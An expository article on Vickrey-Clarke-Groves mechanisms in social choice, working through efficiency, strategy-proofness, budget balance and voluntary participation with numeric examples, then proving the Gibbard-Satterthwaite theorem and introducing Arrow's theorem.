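# Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms for social choice, their impossibility theorems and the sink agent

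## Choosing for a group when preferences are private

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanisms are procedures for choosing one option on behalf of a group. Each member reports how much money every option is worth to them, the group takes the option with the highest total reported value, and members make or receive payments calculated so that nobody can gain by reporting dishonestly. The procedures are named after the economists William Vickrey, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves, who published the underlying ideas in 1961, 1971 and 1973. They belong to mechanism design, the branch of economic theory that starts from the outcome a group ought to reach and looks for rules that would lead self-interested people to it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), a survey that accompanied that year's economics prize, traces the field to Leonid Hurwicz. In 1960 Hurwicz described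 a mechanism as a communication system in which participants send messages and a rule fixed in advance turns those messages into an outcome.

Such problems are common. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) mentions friends picking a film, firms sharing time on a supercomputer they own jointly, and residents deciding on a stadium or a library. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gives the example of farmers who must split the cost of an irrigation system. In each case the right decision depends on how much the participants care, which only they know and may have reason to misstate. A farmer who wants the irrigation can feign indifference to avoid paying for it, and one who expects to pay nothing can exaggerate how much he wants it. Paul Samuelson described the incentive to understate in 1954, writing of public goods that "it is in the selfish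 interest of each person to give false signals". Until about 1970, economists generally thought the problem could not be solved.

### Options, valuations and utility

The standard model has n agents and a set of options, from which the group chooses one. Each agent i has a valuation vᵢ, known only to that agent, where vᵢ(a) is how much option a is worth to the agent in money. A profile v = (v₁, …, vₙ) lists one valuation for each agent. An agent's domain is the set of valuations that the model permits the agent to have. A rule that fails when agents may value the options in any way sometimes works when their valuations have a known structure.

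Take three neighbours who must choose between options A and B for a strip of land they share. Their true valuations are these:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 40 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 30 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 40 | 50 |

The zeros are a convenience. Agent 1 may place some value on B, but only the difference matters, which is that agent 1 values A at 40 more than B. Adding 100 to both of agent 1's numbers would describe the same preferences and raise both column totals by 100, so the comparison between A and B wouldn't change.

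Money enters through payments. Write pᵢ for the money agent i pays, with a negative pᵢ meaning that agent i receives money. (Some authors count money received as positive, which reverses every sign.) The model then assumes that each agent wants to maximise

uᵢ = vᵢ(a) − pᵢ.

Each agent has quasi-linear utility, which is the value it places on the chosen option minus its payment. If the group chooses B and agent 2 pays 12, agent 2's utility is 30 − 12 = 18. Nisan, in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, calls money a yardstick here. A ranking shows only that agent 2 prefers B to A, while a valuation also shows by how much.

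### Choosing the option with the greatest total

A social choice function, f, is a rule that maps every profile of reported preferences to one option, f(v). Majority voting between A and B is a social choice function, and so is the rule "always A". An efficient social choice function picks an option with the greatest total valuation:

f(v) maximises Σᵢ vᵢ(a) over all options a.

We write W(v) for the greatest total attainable at the profile v. For the neighbours, W(v) = 50 and B is the efficient choice, because 30 + 20 exceeds 40. Efficiency here concerns only which option is chosen, not who gains from it (agent 1 gets nothing from B) or what anyone pays.

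If the group asks the neighbours for their valuations and chooses the option with the larger total, with no payments, an agent can gain by exaggerating. When all three answer honestly, the totals are 40 for A and 50 for B, and the group chooses B, the efficient option. If agent 1 instead reports that A is worth 60, the group chooses A, and agent 1's utility rises from 0 to 40. Agents 2 and 3 lose 50 between them, so the group is worse off by 10. Any report above 50 would have the same effect, and agent 1 would pay nothing. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) shows more generally that when a group carries out a project if and only if the reports sum to more than zero, a supporter whose honest report would let the project fail does better by reporting a number large enough to save it.

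Agents 2 and 3 can inflate their reports too, and then the outcome depends on who names the largest number. A ceiling on reports does not solve this problem. If nobody may report more than 100, each neighbour does best to report 100 for the favoured option and 0 for the other, whatever the rest do. B then wins by 200 to 100, the same result as a majority vote. In a majority vote between two options, nobody gains by voting against their own preference, but the vote ignores the size of the valuations, as Osborne and Rubinstein point out. If A were worth 70 to agent 1, A would be the efficient choice, and the neighbours would still vote two to one for B. With three or more options, voters can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under any rule that lets more than one voter affect the outcome.

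### Mechanisms and honest reports

Payments can make a large report costly. A mechanism is a social choice function f together with a payment rule p = (p₁, …, pₙ), where pᵢ(v) is what agent i pays when the reports are v. The payments may all be zero, as they were when the neighbours added up their reports.

The wrong charge gives neighbours a reason to understate their values instead of exaggerating them. Suppose each neighbour must pay whatever they reported for the chosen option. Honest reports of 30 and 20 now leave agents 2 and 3 with zero utility. If agent 2 reports 21 instead, B still wins by 41 to 40, and agent 2 keeps 9. Agent 3 also has a reason to underreport, and if both do so without knowing what the other will report, B may lose. Nisan makes the same comparison for the sale of a single item, where bidders exaggerate if the winner gets it free and understate if the winner pays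 the winning bid.

The property that both schemes lack is strategy-proofness. Write v₋ᵢ for the reports of everyone except agent i. A mechanism is strategy-proof if, for every agent i, every true valuation vᵢ, every alternative report v′ᵢ and every v₋ᵢ,

vᵢ(f(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(f(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ)) − pᵢ(v′ᵢ, v₋ᵢ).

The inequality means that an honest report is at least as good for each agent as any other report, whatever the others report. Both sides use the true vᵢ because a lie can change the outcome and the payment, but not how much the agent values each outcome. The condition must hold even when the other agents are lying or mistaken, so a neighbour in a strategy-proof mechanism need not guess what the others will do. The condition allows ties, so some lies may leave an agent no worse off, but none can leave the agent better off.

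Here f needs to be both strategy-proof and efficient. An efficient f maximises the total of the reported valuations, which are the true valuations only if people report truthfully.

### Where the money goes

Payments have to go somewhere. A mechanism has budget balance if the payments sum to exactly zero at every profile of reports:

Σᵢ pᵢ(v) = 0 for every v.

Budget balance means that whatever some members pay, other members receive. If the neighbours choose B and agents 2 and 3 pay 5 each, the budget balances when agent 1 receives 10. If agent 1 receives nothing, there is a surplus of 10. A surplus is money left over, Σᵢ pᵢ(v) > 0, and a deficit is money missing, Σᵢ pᵢ(v) < 0. Budget balance requires the payments to sum to zero at every valuation profile, not just at the neighbours' actual valuations.

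The reason to care becomes plain on adding up everyone's utility:

Σᵢ uᵢ = Σᵢ vᵢ(f(v)) − Σᵢ pᵢ(v).

The members' total utility is the total value of the chosen option minus the surplus. If the efficient choice leaves a surplus of 10, the neighbours' total utility is 40, no more than they would have had from choosing A with no payments. A deficit makes the members better off, but only because somebody outside the group covers it. Nath and Sandholm consider it highly impractical for friends choosing a film to find a third party to take a surplus away. If the surplus is instead returned to the members, an agent who expects a share may have a reason to report in a way that enlarges it.

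Voluntary participation, also called individual rationality, is the last of the basic requirements: no agent ends up worse off than by staying out. If staying out is worth zero, the condition is

vᵢ(f(v)) − pᵢ(v) ≥ 0 for every agent i and every v,

where v contains the true valuations. A rule that chose B and charged agent 1 anything at all would violate it, since B is worth nothing to agent 1. The zero needs some care in applications. In an auction, a bidder who stays away gets nothing and pays nothing. A neighbour who stays away from the meeting still has to live beside whatever the others decide, so what "staying out" is worth depends on what the group may do in that neighbour's absence.

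### What quasi-linear utility takes for granted

All these formulas subtract payments from valuations, which builds two assumptions into the model. *Almost Quasi-linear Utilities in Disguise* (Nehama, 2019) separates them.

Quasi-linearity rules out income effects for each agent, meaning that what an option is worth to an agent does not change with how much money the agent has or has just paid. Agent 2 would give up 30 to have B instead of A, whether rich or poor and whatever else the agent paid that day. Nehama lists shortage of cash, changes in wealth and aversion to risk as things that break the assumption. For example, a neighbour with 10 in the bank might want 30 in compensation for losing B but be unable to offer more than 10 to keep it, so no single number serves as the valuation. The assumption is probably harmless for small stakes among people with ordinary savings, but it is not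 harmless for a decision that could make someone lose their house.

Without quasi-linearity, few strategy-proof rules remain when agents may have any preferences over the options. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the prospects for such rules as poor. More is possible in narrower settings such as auctions, where work continues. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026) allows for income effects and examines which strategy-proof auctions with voluntary participation waste no objects, subsidise no bidder and treat identical bidders alike. These conditions single out a mechanism that theorists had previously justified on grounds of efficiency.

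The other assumption is that a unit of money lost by agent 1 counts the same as a unit gained by agent 2 or 3. We need it to conclude that B is better for the group because 50 exceeds 40. Osborne and Rubinstein show that this assumption can conflict badly with ordinary ideas of fairness. In their example, two wealthy people benefit slightly from a project and value it at 100 each. The project significantly hurts 99 poor people, who would pay only 1 each to stop it because they are poor. The sum is 200 − 99 = 101, so the efficient decision is to go ahead.

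Payments make an honest report optimal for agent i because of how agent i trades off options against its own payment. The argument would still hold if the designer charged each agent in a different and incomparable currency. Nehama calls it a misconception that payments produce honest reports because money is a common measure of everyone's welfare. The designer only needs to be able to fine each agent on a continuous scale. Someone who rejects comparisons of welfare in money can therefore object to efficiency as a goal, but not to strategy-proofness on that ground. Budget balance does need a common currency, if only because payments in different currencies cannot be added up.

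### Why it is enough to study honest reports

In the mechanisms defined so far, agents report their valuations directly. Real institutions often use less direct procedures, such as bidding in rounds, bargaining or votes on amendments. By the revelation principle, if each agent has a dominant strategy in such a procedure, meaning a plan of action that is best whatever the others do, then a strategy-proof mechanism based on reported valuations can achieve the same result. To see why, suppose the neighbours use such a procedure, but each of them now reports a valuation to a clerk, who carries out the plan that is best for someone with that valuation. Lying can't help, because the clerk would then carry out a plan that is no better for that neighbour than the one for the true valuation. The new procedure is therefore strategy-proof, and, as Nisan notes in giving this proof, it leads to the same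 choice and the same payments as the old one.

Allan Gibbard stated the first version of the principle in 1973, and by the end of the decade Roger Myerson and other economists had extended it to weaker equilibrium concepts. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (Novikov, 2026) pairs it with the "fair play principle" that V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969. Burkov belonged to a Soviet research tradition whose members and Western counterparts did not at first cite each other. The principle has limits. The original procedure may have other equilibria with worse outcomes, and a procedure with several rounds may save people from having to value every option. But if no strategy-proof direct mechanism can achieve some combination of properties, no procedure with dominant strategies can either.

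This lets us ask mathematically which of strategy-proofness, efficiency, budget balance and voluntary participation a group can have together. Adding up reports without payments balances the budget, leaves none of the neighbours worse off than zero, and would choose efficiently if they were honest, but it is not strategy-proof. Always choosing A is strategy-proof, balances the budget and also leaves none of the three worse off than zero, but the choice doesn't depend on what they want.

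## Payments that make honest reports optimal (1961–1973)

Vickrey arrived at his payments while studying markets with few traders, Clarke while studying the provision of public goods, and Groves while studying the pay of managers in large organisations. In all three schemes, an agent's own report affects what the agent pays only by changing the option that the group chooses.

### Vickrey's auction and marketing agency

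The simplest example is an auction of a single object. In 1961 Vickrey proposed, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, that the highest sealed bid should win and the winner should pay the second-highest bid. Narahari (2012), in *The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms*, uses five bidders who value an object at 20, 15, 12, 10 and 6. The options are the five possible winners, and each bidder cares only about the option in which he wins, so it is efficient to give the object to the first bidder. If everyone bids honestly under Vickrey's rule, the first bidder wins and pays 15.

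A bid in this auction decides whether the bidder wins, but not what the winner pays. The first bidder gains 20 − 15 = 5 with any bid above 15, and would lose that gain by bidding below 15. The second bidder could win only by bidding more than 20, and would then pay 20 for something worth 15 to him. Honest bidding is therefore best for both, whatever the others bid.

If the winner pays his own bid, bidders bid less than the object is worth to them, and how much less they should bid depends on what they expect from their rivals. Vickrey worked out the case in which each of N bidders draws a value at random, with all values between 0 and 1 equally likely. In equilibrium each bids (N − 1)/N of his value, so five bidders would each bid four-fifths of it. The seller receives (N − 1)/(N + 1) on average whether the winner pays his own bid or the second-highest bid. When the bidders are not alike,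 the one who values the object most may bid too low and lose if the winner pays his own bid. Vickrey also valued his second-price rule because it spares bidders the effort of studying one another. Stamp collectors had been using second-price auctions since the nineteenth century, as Lucking-Reiley (2000) describes in *Vickrey Auctions in Practice*.

Vickrey's article opens with a more ambitious scheme, for a divisible commodity with few buyers and sellers. A public marketing agency buys the whole supply and resells it. Sellers report how much they would supply at each price, and buyers report how much they would demand. The price at which total supply equals total demand determines how much each person trades. But for each unit, the agency pays a seller the price that would have cleared the market if that seller had stopped at that unit. A seller who understates his costs therefore has to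 deliver extra units for less than they cost him to produce, and one who overstates them loses more in payments than he saves by producing less. The agency charges buyers by the corresponding rule.

The agency pays out more than it takes in. Vickrey doubted that the full scheme could justify its cost to the public. He saw no way to make it cheaper without using outside information about the right price or again giving traders a reason to misreport.

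### Giving each agent the group's objective

The payment that Groves later published makes the common logic explicit. Agent i wants to maximise vᵢ(a) − pᵢ, while the group wants the option that maximises

vᵢ(a) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a),

where the second term adds up the valuations of everyone except i. The two aims conflict because agent i has no stake in that second term. A payment can supply one. Suppose the group pays agent i the others' total reported value of whichever option it chooses, so that pᵢ = −Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)). Agent i's utility is then the value of the chosen option to agent i plus its reported value to the others.

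An efficient f picks the option with the greatest total reported value. If agent i reports honestly, that total equals agent i's utility, so f picks the best option for agent i. A lie can only leave the choice unchanged or move it to an option that is no better for agent i.

In the example of the three neighbours, agent 1 values A at 40, and agents 2 and 3 value B at 30 and 20. If they choose B under these payments, agent 1 receives 50, agent 2 receives 20 and agent 3 receives 30, so each has a utility of 50. Agent 1 no longer wants to swing the choice to A, which would give it a utility of 40 and no payment, because the others place no value on A. But the payments total 100 for a decision worth 50. In general they total (n − 1)W(v), because each agent's valuation is included in the payments to all n − 1 others.

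The group can recover money by charging agent i an amount hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) that depends only on what the others report. This gives the Groves payment,

pᵢ(v) = hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)),

and a mechanism that combines it with an efficient choice is a Groves mechanism.

The function hᵢ can be anything at all. To prove this, hold the others' reports v₋ᵢ fixed. If agent i reports the true valuation vᵢ, f chooses the option with the greatest total at (vᵢ, v₋ᵢ), and agent i's utility is

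W(vᵢ, v₋ᵢ) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

If a lie leads f to choose some option a′ instead, agent i's utility is

vᵢ(a′) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(a′) − hᵢ(v₋ᵢ).

The term hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) appears in both expressions, so it cancels when we compare them. This leaves the greatest attainable total and the total at a′, which cannot be larger. The same is true for every v₋ᵢ, whether or not the other agents are honest, so the mechanism is strategy-proof. For example, agent 1 would still do best to report honestly if charged a fixed fee of 1,000, or a fee equal to the square of agent 2's report for B.

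The argument fails if hᵢ depends on agent i's own report, since the agent might then accept a worse option for a smaller charge. It also needs f to find the true maximum. If f sometimes selects an option that is only fairly good, an agent may gain by lying to make it select a better one. Holmström later proved in *Groves' Scheme on Restricted Domains* (1979) that, on a wide class of domains, no other payments make an efficient choice strategy-proof.

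Narahari notes that under the formula, an agent pays the same amount for any two reports that lead to the same choice. If changing the report changes the choice, the agent's payment changes by the same amount as the others' total reported value, in the opposite direction.

### From managers' pay to dominant strategies

Groves came to this payment from the theory of teams, the study of how people with a common goal but different information should make decisions. In *Incentives in Teams* (1973), he asked how an organisation could get self-interested managers to behave like a team. He modelled a conglomerate whose subunits earn separate profits and affect one another only through the decisions of a head, such as how to divide a scarce resource among them. Each manager knows the conditions in one subunit and sends the head a message about them. A manager whose only pay is the subunit's profit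 may gain by sending a false message.

Groves compared his scheme with two ordinary ways of paying managers. A wage that a manager loses by doing the wrong thing gives good incentives only if the head already knows what the right thing was. A share in the organisation's profit requires less knowledge, but one manager's bad decision cuts everyone's pay. Under Groves's scheme, each manager keeps their subunit's profit and also receives the profit that the head expects the other subunits to make, based on all the messages, minus a constant that works like a franchise fee. The head needs no information beyond the messages and does not have to know how accurate they are. A manager's pay still depends on the other managers' messages, but not on how well they run their subunits afterwards.

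Groves proved in 1973 that honest messages and correct decisions are best for each manager provided that all the other managers also send honest messages and decide correctly, which is weaker than strategy-proofness. Groves and Loeb (1975), in *Incentives and public inputs*, obtained the stronger result for a group of firms that share an input supplied by a central agency. As d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe the model in *Incentive Games with Incomplete Information*, each firm declares the revenue it would earn at every level of the input, and the agency supplies the level that maximises total declared revenue minus the cost. Each firm ends up with its own true revenue plus the revenues that the others declared, minus both the whole cost of the input and an amount that its own declaration does not affect.

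Holmström credits Groves and Loeb with showing that honesty is a dominant strategy when agents communicate everything they know, rather than sending partial messages as in the conglomerate. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe the same result as a Nash equilibrium, in which each firm's declaration is best given what the others declare. The two descriptions are consistent because honest declarations form an equilibrium whatever the firms' true revenues are. Any declaration the other firms might make, true or false, would be honest for some possible revenues, so an honest declaration is the best reply to it. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy.

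### Charging for the loss to others

A constant such as Groves's franchise fee makes it hard to know in advance whether the payments will leave a surplus or a deficit. Clarke's choice of hᵢ usually prevents a deficit. Write W(v₋ᵢ) for the greatest total valuation that the other agents could reach if agent i were absent. In the Clarke mechanism, hᵢ(v₋ᵢ) = W(v₋ᵢ), so that

pᵢ(v) = W(v₋ᵢ) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)).

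Agent i pays the difference between the best the others could have done alone and what they get from the option actually chosen. In other words, the payment is the loss that agent i's presence causes them. For the neighbours, who choose B, it works out as follows:

| | Others' best total without this agent | Others' total at B | Payment | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 50 (from B) | 50 | 0 | 0 |
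| Agent 2 | 40 (from A) | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Agent 3 | 40 (from A) | 30 | 10 | 10 |

Without agent 2, A would have won by 40 to 20, so agent 2 pays the 20 that agents 1 and 3 together lose from the change to B. Without agent 3, A would have won by 40 to 30, so agent 3 pays 10. Agent 1 does not change the choice, so agent 1 pays nothing. Economists also call this the pivotal mechanism, because only an agent whose report changes the choice pays.

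The payments produce a surplus of 30. If that money leaves the group, the neighbours' total utility is 50 − 30 = 20, half of what they would have had by choosing A with no payments.

Without payments, agent 1 could gain 40 by reporting that A was worth 60. Under the Clarke mechanism, the same lie still makes A win, 60 to 50, but agents 2 and 3 get 0 instead of the 50 they would have had without agent 1. Agent 1 therefore pays 50 for an option worth 40 and ends up with −10 instead of 0. If A were really worth 70 to agent 1, an honest report would make A win at the same charge of 50, for a gain of 20. However, strategy-proofness only rules out gains from lying alone, and agents 2 and 3 could both escape their charges by exaggerating together.

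The others' reports in effect set a price on each option for agent i, and agent i's report cannot change those prices. For agent 1, B is free and A costs 50. For agents 2 and 3, A is free and B costs 20 and 10, respectively. At these prices all three prefer B.

*Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (Clarke, 1971) proposes a scheme for goods that everyone shares. Each person faces a different price schedule, derived from the others' reported demands, yet they all want the same quantity, and this agreement is central to the scheme. To cover the cost, the government first assigns each person a price per unit, with the assigned prices adding up to the unit's cost. Each person then pays a fixed charge and a variable charge. The fixed charge is the assigned price times the quantity the group would have bought if that price had replaced the person's report. The variable charge applies to any units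 between that quantity and the actual one, each priced at its cost minus what the others say it is worth to them.

Suppose three farmers are considering an irrigation channel that costs 90. They value it at 70, 20 and 10, and each has an assigned price of 30. The values sum to 100, so they build it. If farmer 1 had reported nothing, the assigned 30 would have replaced the 70, and they would not have built the channel because the total would have been only 60. Farmer 1 therefore has no fixed charge and pays a variable charge of 90 − (20 + 10) = 60, the cost minus the other farmers' values. They would have built the channel without a report from farmer 2 or farmer 3, so each of those two pays only the fixed charge of 30.

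Of the 60 that Farmer 1 pays, 30 is a share of the cost and 30 equals the loss to the other two, who together pay 60 for something they value at 30. Clarke's contributions therefore equal the assigned cost shares plus the payments given by the formula above, with each person's valuation taken net of their cost share.

The farmers pay 120 towards a cost of 90. Clarke showed that contributions can exceed the cost but never fall short of it, and he expected the excess to be trivial in groups of any size. Under some simplifying assumptions, he estimated the excess at D²/(2(n − 1)) of the cost, where n is the number of people and D is the proportional gap between a person's assigned price and what they would pay for the last unit. For eleven people and a gap of 10 per cent, that is 0.0005 of the cost. These assumptions include that the gap is the same for everyone and that the group can adjust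 the quantity smoothly. The farmers have only a yes-or-no decision and assigned prices far from their valuations, and their excess is a third of the cost. Clarke also assumed that demand for the good does not depend on income. He suggested that the government could pay out the expected excess before anyone reported, so that no report could affect the rebate.

The second-price auction is the Clarke mechanism applied to a single object. When the bidder with a value of 20 wins, the other four get nothing. Without that bidder, their best total would be 15, so the winner pays 15 − 0 = 15. The losers pay nothing because none of them affects the choice. With three identical objects and bidders who want one each, the bidders at 20, 15 and 12 win. Without the bidder at 20, the others could get 15 + 12 + 10 = 37 instead of 27, so that bidder pays 10. The other two winners also pay 10, which is the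 highest losing bid and the price Vickrey recommended for such sales.

Vickrey's marketing agency follows the formula too, since it pays each seller exactly what that seller's supply adds to everyone else's gains. *Incentive-based Decentralization* states the principle as charging people what their choices cost everyone else, or paying them the benefit. Vickrey had therefore published the principle ten years before Clarke's article appeared, but neither Clarke nor Groves cited him. The *Letter Concerning Originality in Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), posted on Clarke's blog, objects to a survey that presents Clarke's and Groves's result as a surprise and mentions Vickrey's contribution only in a footnote. The objection seems fair as far as the principle goes, but Vickrey had applied it only to goods that people buy for their own use. Clarke and Groves extended it to decisions that apply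 to a whole group.

### When the Clarke mechanism never runs a deficit

None of the neighbours, farmers or bidders received money. A sufficient condition for this is that the others could always do at least as well without agent i as they do at the chosen option:

W(v₋ᵢ) ≥ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)) for every agent i and every v.

The left side of the condition minus the right side is pᵢ(v), so no payment is negative and the payments cannot sum to less than zero. Narahari calls the condition "no single agent effect". It holds whenever the set of options stays the same after any one agent leaves, because W(v₋ᵢ) is then the maximum over a set that includes f(v). This is the case for the neighbours. The condition also holds in the auction, because a bidder's departure never makes it harder for the rest to get the object.

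The condition fails when an agent brings something that the others cannot replace. Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth 4 to him and 10 to the only buyer. Relative to no trade, a trade is worth −4 to the seller and 10 to the buyer, so trading is efficient. Without the seller there is nothing to buy, so the buyer's best total is 0, and the seller's payment is 0 − 10 = −10, which means he receives 10. Without the buyer, the seller keeps the object and loses nothing, so the buyer pays 0 − (−4) = 4. The deficit is 6, which is the entire gain from the trade.

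Vickrey's agency loses money for the same reason, and later work on two-sided trade showed that such losses are hard to avoid. Budget balance is stricter than avoiding a deficit, because it requires the payments to sum to exactly zero. If agents may have any valuations, no choice of the functions hᵢ achieves this at every profile.

### When participation is voluntary

Substituting the Clarke payment into agent i's utility gives

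uᵢ = vᵢ(f(v)) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(f(v)) − W(v₋ᵢ) = W(v) − W(v₋ᵢ).

Each agent's net gain equals the amount their presence adds to the highest possible total value. In the auction, the winning bidder raises that total from 15 to 20, so their net gain is 5.

Let a₋ᵢ be the option that the others would choose without agent i, and suppose that staying out is worth zero. Participation is voluntary if a₋ᵢ is still available when agent i takes part, and if agent i does not find it harmful, so that vᵢ(a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0. To prove this, note that the group could choose a₋ᵢ with agent i present, and that doing so would produce a total of W(v₋ᵢ) + vᵢ(a₋ᵢ). The greatest total W(v) is at least as large. Hence

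uᵢ = W(v) − W(v₋ᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(a₋ᵢ) ≥ 0.

Participation can fail if an agent's presence removes an option. For example, a tenant values his room at 60, but his two flatmates could let it for 100 if he were not there. His presence costs them 100, so his Clarke payment is 100 and his utility is −40.

The requirement that a₋ᵢ not harm agent i fails more often. Suppose agent 1 values B at −5 and A at 35. The difference is still 40, so the choice, the payments and everyone's best report do not change. But agent 1, who pays nothing, now ends up with −5. Adding a constant to an agent's valuation does not change the agent's incentive to report honestly, but it can change whether the agent wants to participate.

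Similarly, farmer 2 pays 30 for a channel worth 20 to him, which leaves him with −10. Reporting nothing would not help, because he would still owe his assigned price. If he could withdraw and keep his 30, the other two would face a cost of 90 for a channel worth 80 to them. They would not build it, and he would be better off by 10. Clarke's scheme therefore needs a government that can collect the charges as a tax.

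## Why voting without money cannot be strategy-proof (1973–1980)

Groves payments make honesty optimal, but many groups vote without exchanging money. Economists, including Vickrey, had discussed whether a voting system could also make honesty optimal, and some conjectured that none could. Gibbard (1973) proved the conjecture in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* for all nontrivial systems that do not use chance.

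In the simplest model, each voter reports a ranking of the options without ties, and a rule f picks one option for every profile of rankings. The rule is strategy-proof if no voter can ever, by reporting a false ranking, get an option they prefer to the one they would get by reporting their true ranking.

### How voters gain by lying

Nath (2015), in *Mechanism Design with Monetary Transfers*, gives a profile with four voters and four options:

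| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | d | c | d |
| Second choice | b | b | b | b |
| Third choice | c | a | a | c |
| Last choice | d | c | d | a |

Under plurality rule, the option with the most first places wins. Suppose alphabetical order breaks ties. If everyone is honest, d wins with two first places, which is the worst result for voter 1. If voter 1 instead puts c first, c ties with d and wins the tie-break, so voter 1 gets their third choice instead of their last.

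Using the whole ranking doesn't solve the problem. With four options, the Borda count gives an option three points for each first place, two for each second place and one for each third place. Suppose two voters rank the options a, b, c, d and a third ranks them b, a, c, d. Honest reports give a 8 points and b 7. If the third voter reports b, c, d, a instead, a drops to 6 points and b wins.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

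The economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975, and the theorem carries both names. It assumes finitely many voters and options, and it lets each voter have any strict ranking. The range of f is the set of options that f picks at one profile or another. The theorem is as follows:

If f is strategy-proof and its range contains at least three options, then f has a dictator, a voter whose favourite option within the range wins at every profile.

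Conversely, every dictatorship is strategy-proof, because the dictator gets their favorite available option by reporting honestly and nobody else's report affects the outcome.

Many versions of the theorem, including those in *Gibbard Satterthwaite theorem* (Demuynck, 2026) and *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018), assume unanimity, meaning that an option wins if everyone ranks it first. Unanimity puts every option in the range. The version above also covers rules that exclude some options in advance.

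Asking voters for valuations instead of rankings does not get around the theorem. Suppose two valuations rank the options in the same order, but f picks a when a voter reports one and b when the voter reports the other, with the other voters' reports fixed. A voter with either valuation prefers the same option, say a, so a voter whose honest report leads to b would gain by reporting the other valuation. Without payments, a strategy-proof rule therefore has to ignore how strongly people feel. *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2020) likewise concludes that rules based on the intensity of preferences cannot be strategy-proof. Gibbard's own result covers procedures of any form, including those with several rounds. Only trivial ones give every participant a dominant strategy whatever their preferences.

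### A proof that narrows a group to one voter

The proof below follows Ninjbat's plan. It starts from the group of all voters, who can get any option by agreeing on it, and finds smaller and smaller groups with the same power. Let f be strategy-proof with at least three options in its range, and let a, b and c be any options in the range.

Suppose one voter changes their report and the outcome changes from a to b. The old ranking must have a above b, because otherwise a voter who held it would gain by reporting the new one. The new ranking must have b above a, because otherwise a voter who held it would gain by reporting the old one. So the voter must have moved b from below a to above it. Now suppose f picks a and any number of voters change their rankings without moving any option from below a to above it. Making the changes one voter at a time shows that f still picks a. This property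 is called monotonicity, and it is the only consequence of strategy-proofness that the rest of the proof uses.

Monotonicity implies unanimity within the range. If an option a is in the range, f picks a at some profile. Moving from that profile to any other in which everyone ranks a first raises no option above a, so f still picks a.

It also follows that f never picks b when everyone ranks a above b. If it did, every voter could move a to first place and b to second. No option would rise above b, so f would still pick b, although everyone now ranks a first.

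Say that a group G can force a over b if f picks a when every member of G ranks a first and b second and everyone else ranks b first and a second. By monotonicity, the order of the remaining options makes no difference. If G can force a over b, then f never picks b when all of G rank a above b. Suppose f did pick b at such a profile. Let every voter move a and b to the top, keeping their relative order, and then let everyone outside G put b first and a second. No option rises above b in either step, so f must still pick b. But f picks a at this profile, because G can force a over b.

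Now take a group G that can force a over b, divide it into two parts, H and K, and consider these rankings, with all other options further down:

| | Members of H | Members of K | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | a | c | b |
| Second choice | b | a | c |
| Third choice | c | b | a |

All of G rank a above b, so f does not pick b and must pick a or c. Only the members of H rank a above c. If f picks a, moving a and c to the top of every ranking, in their existing order, leaves a as the outcome, so H can force a over c. Only the members of K rank c above b, so if f picks c, the same reasoning shows that K can force c over b.

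The argument also works if H or K is empty. An empty group cannot force anything, because f picks any option that everyone ranks first. So if K is empty, G can force a over c, and if H is empty, G can force c over b. A group that can force a over b can therefore also force a over any third option, and any third option over b. Repeating this step covers every pair, so a group that can force one option over another can force any option over any other.

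The group of all voters has this power, by unanimity. If a group with this power is divided in two, one of the parts has the power too, so repeated division leads to a single voter who has it. Then f never picks an option if this voter prefers another option in the range, so the voter is a dictator.

The argument uses each assumption. The table needs a third option, c, and voters who may hold any of its three rankings. Since f is deterministic, it must pick either a or c and cannot choose between them at random. The divisions end because the number of voters is finite.

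### Dictators and dummy voters

A dummy agent is one whose report never affects the chosen option. With strict rankings, a dictatorship makes every voter except the dictator a dummy. A group of n voters that uses a strategy-proof rule with three or more possible outcomes must therefore ignore n − 1 reports.

If voters may report ties, ballots other than the dictator's can matter. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, describes a "serial dictatorship", in which a "prime henchman" chooses among the dictator's top options, but only when the dictator reports a tie for first place.

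A rule fails the test if even one voter could gain by lying at one profile, so the theorem does not show how often voters could gain. Bonifacio (2023), in *Trade-off between Manipulability and Dictatorial Power*, looks at individual profiles under rules that, like plurality, depend only on first choices and never pick an option if everyone prefers another. Suppose that a voter whose favourite lost could change the outcome from d to c. A voter with the same favourite who prefers c to d would then gain by lying, because the rule ignores everything below first place. A profile therefore offers no such opening only if no voter whose favourite lost can change the result alone. In a plurality landslide, for example, no single voter has a reason to lie, because the winner's supporters already have their favourite and no single voter on the losing side can change the result.

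### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 is about rules that combine voters' rankings into a group ranking. The first of its two conditions is that the group ranks a above b whenever every voter does. The second, called independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's order of a and b depends only on how the voters order those two options. With at least three options and all strict rankings allowed, the only rules that meet both conditions always copy the same voter's ranking.

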